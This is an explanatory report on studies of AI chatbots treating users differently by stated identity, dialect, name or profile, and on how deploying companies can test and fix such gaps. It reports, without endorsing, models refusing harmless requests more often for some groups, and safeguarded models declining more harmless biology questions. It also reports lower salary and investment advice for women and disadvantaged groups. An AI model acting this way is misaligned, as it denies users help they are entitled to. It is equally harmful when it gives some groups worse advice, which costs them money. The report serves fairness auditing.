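In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5's refusals depended on who was asking. Simulated users introduced themselves and then made requests that the model sometimes refused. Politics had the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments or proposals when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. It refused 40% of requests for liberal arguments or proposals when the user was liberal and 68% when the user was conservative. It also seemed to guess users' politics from other facts, including which American football team they supported.

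Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian Americans than from other ethnic groups. Some of these differences may come from details of the users' introductions, which weakens the evidence of discrimination. ChatGPT had written only five introductions for each group, and only those for women mentioned gender. Refusals of restricted information also differed significantly between two sets of introductions for users of the same race. The researchers had selected requests that GPT-3.5 refused only some of the time, so the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen.

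*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared how two small open-weight models responded to users who stated an identity and to users who only wrote in a dialect. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence in 1,743 of 13,206 replies, or about 13%. Of these, 38 were outright refusals and the rest were conversational evasions, such as a request to see the full prompt.

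The researchers conclude that stating an identity makes refusals more likely and that dialect makes them less likely. The first claim has better support. Gemma evaded the task 95 times in roughly 2,200 replies to plain requests in standard English, but 630 times when users said they were Black. It did so a combined 848 times when users said they were white or Singaporean. Every introduction therefore made evasions much more common, and saying the user was Black had the largest effect. The introductions differed by a single word, so it is hard to attribute the differences between these groups to anything except the stated identity.

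The effect of dialect was less consistent. Relative to the plain request, evasions fell to 16 with Singaporean English but rose slightly, to 116, with African American English. Dialect therefore seems to reduce evasions mainly in comparison with stating an identity.

Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words. That may be right, but almost none of the evasions looked like safety refusals. Putting an introduction first may instead have made Gemma worse at identifying the task. Haq and Saldías's result doesn't contradict the failures of Rufus, because only the instruction in their test was in dialect, while the sentence to complete was in standard English. Replies to dialect prompts were slightly more negative about politics and religion, which the researchers see as a sign of weaker safeguards.

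### Religion and nationality

There is very little evidence on users' religion. The closest study, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), measured how often 16 open-weight models refused harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was, after being told to take on an identity. On average, the models refused 8.3% of the time when playing a Muslim, 5.6% when playing a Christian and 4.5% when playing an atheist. But a model that refuses to play a Muslim may still answer Muslim customers well.

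The refusal rates behind those averages also varied widely between models. When given an identity to play, Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness ratings, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Google's later Gemma 2 9B refused more than its Gemma 7B, at 13.2% compared with 0.2%. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a newer model will refuse less, or that a finding about one model applies to the one it uses.

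There is a little more evidence on nationality, but the results are mixed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used biographies based on those of real doctoral students, which were less exaggerated than the invented ones. Claude 3 Opus correctly answered 78.2% of the questions about common misconceptions without a biography, 75.8% with an Iranian man's, 72.3% with an Iranian woman's and 82.2% with a Chinese man's. GPT-4 showed essentially no difference between countries. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, users who said they were Singaporean received slightly fewer refusals than those who said they were white.

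Refusal rates by language are a poor substitute for refusal rates by nationality, since many people use chatbots in a second language, but they do show how newer models behave. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often four models declined medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Outright refusal has nearly disappeared, at least on this kind of question, although a model's answers in Zulu can still be poor.

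Nationality is harder to test than race or religion because a company sometimes has a legal reason to treat countries differently. *Refusal Is Not Scored* found this problem in its own comparison, where a refusal of a prompt about North Korea might be due to sanctions rather than bias against North Koreans. A bank testing its chatbot would face the same problem with customers from any sanctioned country, and should analyse those results separately.

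## Different advice for the same question

A bank's chatbot could serve every customer without errors or refusals and still advise women differently from men, because advice always leaves some options out. For example, someone with a job offer could negotiate salary, shares, parental leave, a start date and perhaps twenty other things, but a chatbot will emphasize only a few. If it emphasizes shares to men and parental leave to women, a woman who had not thought of asking for shares will probably not ask for them.

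A chatbot has the most room to vary its advice by demographic group when a request is open-ended and gives little information. The right answer to "how should I invest my savings?" depends on the user's age, debts, plans and tolerance for risk. If the user leaves these out, the model has to ask or assume, and a name or stated gender can influence what it assumes. Real requests leave a lot out. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked about 1,000 US adults to write prompts for financial advice. The descriptions of their own finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

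Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four older models, including GPT-4o Mini, both kinds of question. They first had the models answer exam questions in the role of a woman, a man, a refugee and so on. Accuracy differed significantly between two identities in only 5 of 720 comparisons, fewer than chance alone would usually produce. When users with such identities asked what salary to request, the models' answers differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons. The contrast is only suggestive, because the identity belonged to the model in the first test and to the user in the second.

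### What to ask for in a new job

Born and colleagues deliberately told the models little about the user. In their first study, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, based on what professionals had typed into a negotiation-coaching tool during executive courses at two US universities. The user stated a gender, an age of 35 or 45, and a job as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant, but didn't mention family or preferences. On average, the models recommended a salary $2,408 higher for men, and the recommendation was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

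Men and women got similar advice about standard items such as health and retirement benefits, but the advice differed on less standard ones. Advice to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89% of all mentions of client engagement, 64% of those of severance packages and 61% of those of stock options.

The second study was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap of $5,820 therefore depends heavily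 on which models a researcher includes, and Born and colleagues advise against relying on it.

These gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model, so they would be hard to spot in individual replies. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 54% to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The models also recommended wider negotiating ranges for men. Claude's recommended range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

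Each model then ranked 25 negotiable items by priority. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. At that ratio, a model that put it in the top ten for half the men would do so for about 70% of the women. The odds were 2.26 times as high for parental leave and 1.61 times as high for flexible hours. For men, the models gave more priority to stock options, relocation assistance, severance packages and a higher salary. So they advised women both to ask for less money and to treat it as less important. Wellness programmes were the only item with no significant difference.

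The researchers asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each item with a family's main caregiver or its main breadwinner. In line with traditional gender roles, the more people associated an item with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women. The rank correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. With only 25 items, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.86 to −0.45, but even −0.45 would be a clear relationship.

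The second study used only stereotypically White names because earlier audits suggested that race might also affect negotiation advice. It therefore cannot show whether a Black woman would get the same advice as a White woman, or whether the gender gap is similar among Black candidates.

### Salary advice by ethnicity, migrant status and religion

Sorokovikova and colleagues varied the ethnicity, sex and migrant status of simulated users. Each user stated an identity, such as "I am a Hispanic person" or "I am a refugee", and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver in one of five fields. The reply had to be a single dollar figure. The researchers repeated each request 30 times and compared every pair of identities within the same category. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, while about 20 would do so by chance at the usual threshold.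 Women, people of colour and Hispanic users tended to get lower figures. Among the migrant groups, expatriates usually got the highest figures and refugees the lowest.

The researchers next compared two deliberately extreme profiles, one combining the identities with the highest average figures and the other those with the lowest. A "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher recommendations than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Few people would describe themselves so fully in one message. The migrant labels also carry information about work. "Expatriate" suggests someone sent abroad by an employer, so a model might infer seniority from it, but that explanation does not work for "Hispanic".

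Newer models still differ, but not always in the same direction. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, with 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Most of the prompts came from simulated Indian technology workers who asked about a starting salary, a raise, a counter-offer or a freelance price. The worker stated one of 87 identities, such as a caste, a religion, a region or a disability. For each pair of identities *a* and *b*, the researchers calculated

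gap = |*S*₍a₎ − *S*₍b₎| / ((*S*₍a₎ + *S*₍b₎) / 2) × 100

where *S* is the number the model recommended. If a model tells one user to ask for 1,000,000 rupees and another to ask for 1,200,000, the difference of 200,000 is 18.2% of their average. The gap averaged 20.2% across the nine models. It was smallest for Gemini 3 Flash (8.1%) and largest for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model (37.9%).

The average gap ignores which user got more, so a model that gave everyone erratic figures would have a large gap even if no group did better overall. The researchers therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order every time). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.34 in Hinglish, with a moderate average gap of 12.0%. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gaps but the lowest consistency. Their advice is unreliable, but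 much of the variation does not favour any group.

The favoured groups also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended more for Jains and less for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs than its average across religions, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 treated the religions almost alike. A deployer that switched from Opus to Haiku to save money could introduce a religious disparity, even though both models come from the same provider.

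### Gender, caste and district in India

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) reports on 31,734 replies from GPT-4o, an older model, to invented Indian users who asked for financial advice. The model also had to estimate each user's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. When the profiles gave neither caste nor district, the men's estimated total after the advice was 46.8% higher than the women's. When the profiles named one of India's 777 districts, the gap was 7.9%.

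The gender gap was smaller among users with a district, but this seems to be because they were all 25 years old, while the others ranged from 18 to 70. Among users without a district, the gap was 48.7% at age 70 but only 3.6%, and not statistically significant, at age 25. At that age, it was no smaller with a district than without one. The comparison is therefore not evidence for Mahajan's suggestion that the model relies more on gender when it does not know where someone lives. Giving a chatbot more of the relevant facts may still make it less likely to fall back on stereotypes, which would be a simple remedy for deployers.

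The 46.8% figure also overstates the difference in the advice, because GPT-4o assumed that the men started with 60.1% more than the women. Its estimates of the gains from following the advice were closer, at about 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women.

The wording of the advice gives more direct evidence. In one matched pair, the man's advice was to start investing monthly in a mutual fund, while the woman's was to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. In another, the recommended emergency fund was six months' expenses for the man and three months' for the woman. Mahajan sent each profile only once, so these differences may be due to chance. Counts across many replies are more reliable: in the large set with districts, 42.9% of replies to men mentioned risky assets such as shares, compared with 33.5% of replies to women.

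The model's estimates after advice were also about 114,000 rupees lower for members of the Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable, than for people in the "General" category, who are not eligible for caste-based benefits. Users who did not mention caste got about the same estimates as the General category, so GPT-4o seems to treat users as relatively privileged by default.

Some of the tailoring by caste may have been useful. Replies to Scheduled Caste users mentioned government schemes more often than replies to General users (70.7% against 34.0%), and India reserves some schemes for disadvantaged castes. But replies to Scheduled Caste users also mentioned risky assets less often (43.8% against 49.9%) and insurance less often (22.9% against 28.5%), even though a reply can include both insurance and a government scheme.

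### What users write and what the model adds

These experiments measure supply-side differences, which are differences in the replies when only the identity attached to a request changes. They cannot detect demand-side differences, which arise because groups, such as men and women, word their requests differently. Choukhmane and colleagues measured both kinds.

Each participant described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The researchers sent these prompts to GPT-5.2 and used a second model to convert the advice into dollar amounts. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from age 22. Each year, they gave every simulated person a prompt written by a randomly chosen participant of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures updated to match the simulated person's.

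Average wealth at age 60 was $60,000 (4.1%) lower when the researchers used only prompts written by women than when they used only prompts written by men. The amounts saved were almost the same. The difference came mainly from the share of wealth held in stocks, which averaged 2.94 percentage points lower with the women's prompts. Other differences between users mattered about as much. Wealth was $46,000 (4.1%) lower with prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, and $100,000 (5.7%) lower with prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice.

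To separate supply from demand, the researchers set aside the 17% of prompts that revealed the writer's gender, for instance by mentioning being a mother. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the rest, whoever had written them. They then fitted this equation:

*Y* = *β*₍D₎ · FemaleAuthor + *β*₍S₎ · FemaleLabel + *δ* + *ε*

*Y* is that year's change in the share of wealth held in diversified stock funds. FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the prompt and 0 if a man did. FemaleLabel is 1 if the added sentence was "I am a woman" and 0 if it was "I am a man". *δ* gives each combination of age, income and employment its own baseline, so the comparison is between prompts used for similar people. *ε* covers everything else, including chance.

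Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, prompts with a female label had on average the same content as those with a male label. So *β*₍S₎ measures the model's reaction to the label alone, which is the supply side. The other coefficient, *β*₍D₎, measures the difference between women's and men's prompts that carry the same label, which is the demand side. The estimates were −0.54 and −0.96 percentage points. Compared with a man's prompt labelled as a man's, they imply the following changes:

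| Who wrote the prompt | Labelled "I am a man" | Labelled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

Of the total difference of 1.50 points, 0.96 (about two-thirds) came from differences in what women and men wrote, and 0.54 (about one-third) came from the label's effect on the model's advice. The equation assumes that a label has the same effect on women's prompts as on men's. The split also applies to only one year's advice, so it does not show that the model caused one-third of the $60,000 wealth gap.

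When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about twelve times the supply-side effect of the gender label. The advice one user gets from a single question therefore depends far more on random variation than on the label. Over many users, though, the random variation averages out and the label's effect remains.

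Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe products such as certificates of deposit. This demand-side difference may reflect what users know about as well as what they want. A woman may ask about certificates of deposit because nobody ever told her about stock funds. A chatbot that explains only certificates of deposit has done what she asked, but a good adviser would also bring up stock funds. The demand side may also include some bias in the model. If GPT-5.2 inferred a writer's gender from the style of a prompt and reacted to it despite the label, the equation would count that reaction as demand.

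The researchers repeated the experiment with "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White". These labels had no measurable effect on the recommended share in stock funds. The estimated difference from the white label was 0.03 points for the Black label and −0.16 for the Asian label, each with a standard error of 0.18. However, the data are still consistent with an effect of the Asian label almost as large as the one for gender. Differences in what people wrote did affect the share. Prompts by Black participants led to a share 0.66 points higher than prompts by white participants, and prompts by Asian participants led to one 0.65 points lower.

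Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that providers may train models more strictly against reacting to race than to gender. They also warn that such training would target sentences like "I am Black" in particular, and they did not test names or dialect. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same race can shift advice differently, so a bank should not conclude from the result for such explicit statements that its chatbot ignores race.

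### Could the advice simply be accurate?

One defence of these models is that their assumptions about users are reasonable. Women earn less than men on average and may value flexible hours more. If a model has no other information about a user, the best assumption might be that she resembles the average woman.

The salary results are hard to reconcile with this defence. Llama and Claude answered the same questions about the same candidates, yet the gap between Claude's figures for men and women was ten times as large as Llama's. The two gaps cannot both be accurate estimates of the same real difference in pay. The models tested in India also differed in which religions they gave the higher figures. At least some of these models must be wrong about the averages, which is a separate problem from whether a chatbot should apply an average to an individual.

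The defence is stronger for negotiation priorities, where all four models leaned the same way. But the 500 raters judged which items suit a caregiver or a breadwinner, not what women and men want, so their ratings cannot show whether the models reflect real preferences or only stereotypes. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination even if the average is correct. They add that workplaces help shape preferences. They cite research in which the difference between women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when the long-term cost in pay was made clear. A chatbot that recommends flexible hours to women without mentioning that cost could therefore help create the preference its advice is based on.

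Accuracy can justify some of the outputs in the Indian financial study but not others. GPT-4o's estimates of what users owned were higher for men, city dwellers and people in the General category. Mahajan treats this as a sign of realism because surveys in India show similar patterns. The estimates for users in different states also closely tracked those states' economic output per person. Matching real patterns is a reasonable standard for guessing what someone owns, but it does not explain why a woman should save for three months of emergencies and a man for six. If the woman is poorer, as the estimates suggest, she may need the larger emergency fund more than he does.

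Choukhmane and colleagues accept that GPT-5.2 may use gender as a clue to someone's tolerance for risk when it gives investment advice. They call gender a coarse signal and say the user should ideally be able to see such an inference. About 40% of their participants' investment questions already mentioned risk, and for the other 60% the chatbot could ask about the user's risk tolerance.

### From different advice to harm

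These studies can show that a model gives different recommendations to otherwise identical users, which is enough to establish unequal treatment. None of them followed people who acted on the advice, so they cannot show how much money anyone lost.

There are good reasons to expect some loss of earnings. Nair and colleagues cite reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay, and research showing that a suggested number tends to pull later judgements towards it. Born and colleagues point to decades of evidence that what people expect before a negotiation affects what they get. But a woman advised to ask for $15,915 less than a man will not necessarily earn that much less. She may ignore the chatbot or check its figure against a salary website, or the employer may have a fixed pay scale. The format of the tests may matter too, because Sorokovikova and colleagues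 demanded a single figure with no explanation, whereas a typical chatbot gives a range and reasons that a user can question.

The $60,000 difference in wealth rests on stronger assumptions. It applies to people who follow the advice exactly every year until they are 60, and few will. Some early evidence suggests that people do act on such advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study in which investors followed an AI investment adviser's recommendations. A lower equity share also reduces risk along with average returns, and some women would choose it if the chatbot explained the trade-off.

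Whether the advice harms women also depends on what it is compared with. The participants in this survey held about 30% of their wealth in stocks, and a third held none. People who followed GPT-5.2's advice would hold around 65% in stocks on average, and the gap between the advice from women's and men's prompts is small compared with that increase. Many women would probably build up more wealth with this advice than without it, though less than men who followed theirs. A bank could fairly say that its chatbot had helped these women, but that would not answer a complaint of discrimination, which compares a woman's advice with the advice she would have got as a man.

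## What the deploying company's own components change

A bank that builds a chatbot on a rented language model needs to run its own bias tests, even if it has read the provider's results, because the bank's instructions, customer records, documents and filters can create or remove a difference between groups. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) also recommends that deployers, who are closer to users, run rigorous evaluations of their own, because researchers still know little about how a provider's choices affect fairness in finished products.

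### What providers test and publish

OpenAI tests fairness toward the user, but narrowly. In the test it ran on its GPT-5.6 models, a user gives a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, gets a greeting, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o grades the replies for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, had shown a lot of bias. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. If the replies to men and women differed harmfully on 2% of the test requests, OpenAI would publish a figure of 0.2%.

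This figure may not apply to a deployer's own chatbot. The factor of ten reflects OpenAI's traffic, and a careers chatbot may get many more of the hard requests. Requests that exposed GPT-4o-mini's stereotypes may also not expose those of a newer model. A test of male and female names can't show whether the model makes more errors with a dialect or refuses Muslim customers more often. The earlier ChatGPT study on which this test is based also covered four races and ethnicities, but it too relied on names, and OpenAI acknowledges that other information about users probably also matters.

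OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a newer model, has no such test in its chapters on model safety, robustness, health and hallucinations. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in that report without its system-level safeguards, so the results apply to the model rather than a finished product.

Anthropic's published bias tests mostly don't measure whether a model treats users differently because of their demographic group, so a model could do well on all of them and still give women worse investment advice. In one of its 2026 system cards, Anthropic divides the tests into political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark measures third-person fairness, using multiple-choice questions about people in short scenarios to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The political test checks whether Claude treats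 opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

A problem that a provider has fixed in its own chatbot can still appear in a deployer's. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and they had weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai, while it worked on a fix in training. A deployer that rents the model writes its own system prompt, so it does not automatically get the fix. These problems did not involve bias, but a provider could correct a difference in how its model treats demographic groups in the same way.

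### Adding a customer profile

The best evidence that a deployer's additions can create a gap comes from *The Personalization Trap*, by Fang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon (2025). They gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in the system prompt. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, and facts about the user should not change it because the question is about Kevin. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because human reviewers thought a person's background could reasonably affect the answer.

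The profiles described 30 people, each in an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. A historian, for example, was either a professor with inherited wealth or a part-time lecturer who sold blood plasma to pay library fees. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% | 2.7 |
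| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% | −6.9 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better with advantaged profiles, and Qwen2.5 7B did significantly better with disadvantaged ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gaps matter less now than the finding that a profile can create a gap. The scores without a profile are rough because each model answered only a few dozen questions, so a single answer moved the score by about three points. The comparison between the two kinds of profile is more reliable because it averages over 30 profiles of each kind.

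A drop in accuracy after adding a profile may also have little to do with who the user is. When the researchers put unrelated chat history before the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 43.6%, while profiles had lowered it by less than two percentage points. Chat history could also make service unequal. A customer whom the chatbot often misunderstands has to write more messages, and if the deployer feeds all of them back to the model, its next answer may be worse.

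In a second experiment, the profiles varied only in age, gender, religion and race. Mistral Large V2 was 6.1 percentage points less likely to answer correctly for a Muslim user than for a Christian one. A small DeepSeek model was 3.3 points more likely to answer correctly for the Muslim user, a difference just short of statistical significance. A deployer therefore can't infer the direction of a gap in its own chatbot from a study of a different model.

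The researchers also had users ask for advice about their own negative emotions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse recommendations than men, but the difference was about a third as large when the model reasoned at length before answering. Deployers can often choose how much a model reasons, and less reasoning is cheaper and faster. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* used the lowest reasoning settings because those account for most use. A deployer that chooses another setting should test for fairness at that setting.

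### Names and ages in requests for websites

A deployer may pass the model much less than a full user profile. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) tested the effect of a name and an age. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to build a personal website or an online shop, and began each request with an introduction such as "My name is Emily, and I'm 24". For each of 20 such users, they generated ten websites per task and model, 800 in all. Every request started a new chat without memory.

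The researchers checked 120 of the personal websites by hand. Fifteen of the 30 sites for young men had a contact section, compared with six of the 30 for young women. Although the users had mentioned no skills, DeepSeek listed web development as a skill on 14 of 15 sites for young men and three of 15 for young women.

DeepSeek's code also differed by gender. Its online shops averaged 5.45 files and 234 lines of JavaScript for men, compared with 4.31 files and 172 lines for women. The women's shops had more HTML, however, and these counts don't measure how well the shops worked. GPT-4.1's code showed no significant gender difference. Each group had only five names, so one unusual name could have affected the results. The missing contact section is easier to judge because a site without one makes its owner harder to reach.

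Complaints would probably not reveal such differences. Entezami and Endres also had 20 people build a website with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen said ChatGPT had personalised its work for them. All 13 gave examples of content, such as professional skills it had filled in, and nobody mentioned the design or the code.

### Memory, search, fine-tuning and filters

How strongly a stored fact affects replies depends on the memory software as well as the model. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether chatbots could recall a user's preferences and whether they acted on them. For example, a chatbot might recall a pollen allergy when asked but fail to account for it when planning a spring picnic. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled when given the whole conversation history. With Mem0, software that extracts short facts from conversations,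 it acted on 54.6%.

The study did not compare demographic groups. But a deployer that installs memory software so that its chatbot will consider users' allergies may also make it respond more to a remark about church. Memory could also favour people who state their needs directly. With Mem0, the chatbot recalled 97.7% of the preferences users stated outright but only 30.9% of those they mentioned in passing. If one group tends to be less direct, the chatbot will remember less of what its members need, even if it never reacts to their identity.

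Search can create a gap before the model starts to write. This may have happened when Amazon's shopping assistant responded to questions that left out the word "is" by looking for other products. Search can also narrow a gap. If a careers chatbot finds an employer's published pay range and bases its answer on it, the user's name is less likely to affect the figure.

Fine-tuning means training a third-party model further on the deployer's own examples. It changes the model's weights, so it can alter behaviour that the examples don't cover, including behaviour produced by the provider's bias training. Fang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on about 500 pairs of better and worse answers, none of them about emotions. On the emotional understanding test, the model went from favouring advantaged users by 5.5 points to favouring disadvantaged users by 2.3.

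The researchers had designed these examples to reduce the gap. A deployer that trains a model on old customer-service chats could accidentally widen a gap. If its staff were curt with customers who wrote in a dialect, the model may learn to give such customers curt replies too.

Safety filters can greatly change how often the same model completes a request. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept software exploits under OpenAI's standard safeguards, and 92% in a programme for vetted security workers. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18. If adults who write simple English were misclassified as minors more often than other adults, they would get more refusals.

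A filter can also hide bias. If it replaces a model's demeaning replies with refusals, a test that excludes refusals will miss the bias, even though the customers who were refused got no help.

### When the provider changes the model

A new version of the underlying model can change a chatbot's replies even if the deployer changes nothing else. On HealthBench, a public test of health conversations, GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Shorter answers are often better, but a patient who describes symptoms vaguely, perhaps because her English is weak, may depend on a longer answer that covers several possibilities.

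Refusal rates can also change. The research organisation SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that switched its biology tutoring chatbot from Sol to Astra might see about five times as many refusals of harmless questions. Both results are good reasons to repeat the fairness tests, though neither shows that one group lost more than another.

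A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 after its launch. It also warns that the scores it reports for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it first published. A deployer should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, record which version it tested, and test the replacement before switching.

### Finding the component responsible

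To find the cause of a gap, the deployer removes or replaces one component, keeps the test questions and the rest of the system the same, and runs the test again. If the gap shrinks by more than chance would explain, that component contributed to it.

In an invented example, a letting agency's chatbot receives the customer's name and stored memories, along with an instruction to "tailor answers to the customer's background". The agency tests it by sending the same 5,000 questions about flats twice, once under typical English names and once under typical Muslim names. The memories match except that some mention church and others mention a mosque. A reply counts as complete if it lists every suitable flat.

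| Version of the chatbot | Complete replies, English names | Complete replies, Muslim names | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Agency's safety filter off | 89% | 81% | 8 |
| Same search results for each pair | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Neutral memories | 87% | 84% | 3 |
| No instruction to tailor | 88% | 85% | 3 |
| Neutral memories, no instruction to tailor | 87% | 86% | 1 |

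The filter and the search do not contribute to the eight-point gap. Replacing the memories closes five points of it, and so does deleting the instruction. These effects overlap because the instruction makes the model use the memories, so if the agency changes both, the gap shrinks by seven points rather than ten. The remaining one-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. Deleting the instruction is probably the better first step, since the chatbot can then still remember that a customer needs a lift.

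The two success rates matter as well as the gap between them. Without the instruction, customers with Muslim names get complete replies more often, and other customers get them no less often. Lowering both groups' success rates to 75% would also close the gap, but without helping any customers.

Replacing a component is often more informative than removing it. If the agency deleted the memories, the model's input would be shorter, and that alone might improve its answers. Replacing them with neutral memories of the same length avoids this problem. Turning off the search would leave the model guessing which flats exist, so the agency gives it the same search results for both customers in each pair.

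If memory is the cause, the two tests from Feng and colleagues can further narrow down where the fault is. The agency can ask the chatbot for the information it has about each customer. If it gives less information about one group, the fault is probably in what the software stored or retrieved. If it provides the same amount about everyone but uses it differently, the fault is more likely in the model or the instructions.

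The agency cannot switch off the provider's filters or inspect the model's training, but it can try a different model with everything else unchanged. If the gap disappears, the original model contributed to it, which may matter when the companies argue over who is liable. But this does not clear the deployer, because the second model may respond better to the same poor instructions.

### What the remedies cost

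The simplest remedy is to withhold names from the model and let the deployer's software add any greeting. The name then cannot affect the reply unless the customer types it. In the website experiment, only the name and age differed between users, so a service that withheld both would have avoided the differences in replies. A shop's chatbot loses little without the name, but a chatbot that drafts letters needs it. Withholding names also leaves any demographic cues in dialect, topics or memories.

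Limiting memory has helped some models more than others. Fang and colleagues compared giving a model the whole user profile with giving it only the three sentences most relevant to each question. On the full set of 42 questions, the accuracy gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users fell from 6.7 points to 3.7 for Llama 4 Maverick, mostly because accuracy improved for disadvantaged users. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap fell only from 4.8 to 4.0, and accuracy dropped slightly for both groups.

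Limiting memory too much can also harm users. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that stores a user's peanut allergy and then recommends a Thai dish with crushed peanuts. They found that chatbots were already least likely to use stored information about health and therapy. A deployer could keep facts that affect safety or that the customer asked the chatbot to remember, and leave out others unless they are needed to answer a request.

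A clarifying question, for instance about risk tolerance, requires an extra message from the customer, so the chatbot should decide whether to ask based on what information is missing, not on who the customer is. If it questions women more often than men who gave the same details, the remedy itself creates a gap in service quality.

For dialects, the best remedy depends on which component fails. If it is the model, the deployer could train it on common dialect patterns, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for Amazon's assistant. A deployer that cannot train its model could rewrite the question in standard English for the search only, while giving the model the customer's own words. Rewriting adds cost and delay, and a bad rewrite could change the meaning, so the deployer should check that the search finds the right products for speakers of each dialect.

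Telling a model to ignore identity is easy but unreliable. In the film experiment by Yan and colleagues, this instruction sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way. It can also make a model deny real differences between groups. A narrower instruction, such as "use the customer's profile only when the answer depends on it", should do less damage, but the deployer still has to test it.

Training a model to disregard irrelevant profiles goes further. The examples that Fang and colleagues used on Gemma also reduced the gap in a second small model, Qwen3 1.7B, from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models scored higher on a general knowledge test but lower on following instructions, where Gemma fell from 59.5% to 55.4% and Qwen from 60.9% to 58.8%. A customer-service chatbot that follows instructions less well may misapply the refund policy.

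## Testing by changing only the user's identity

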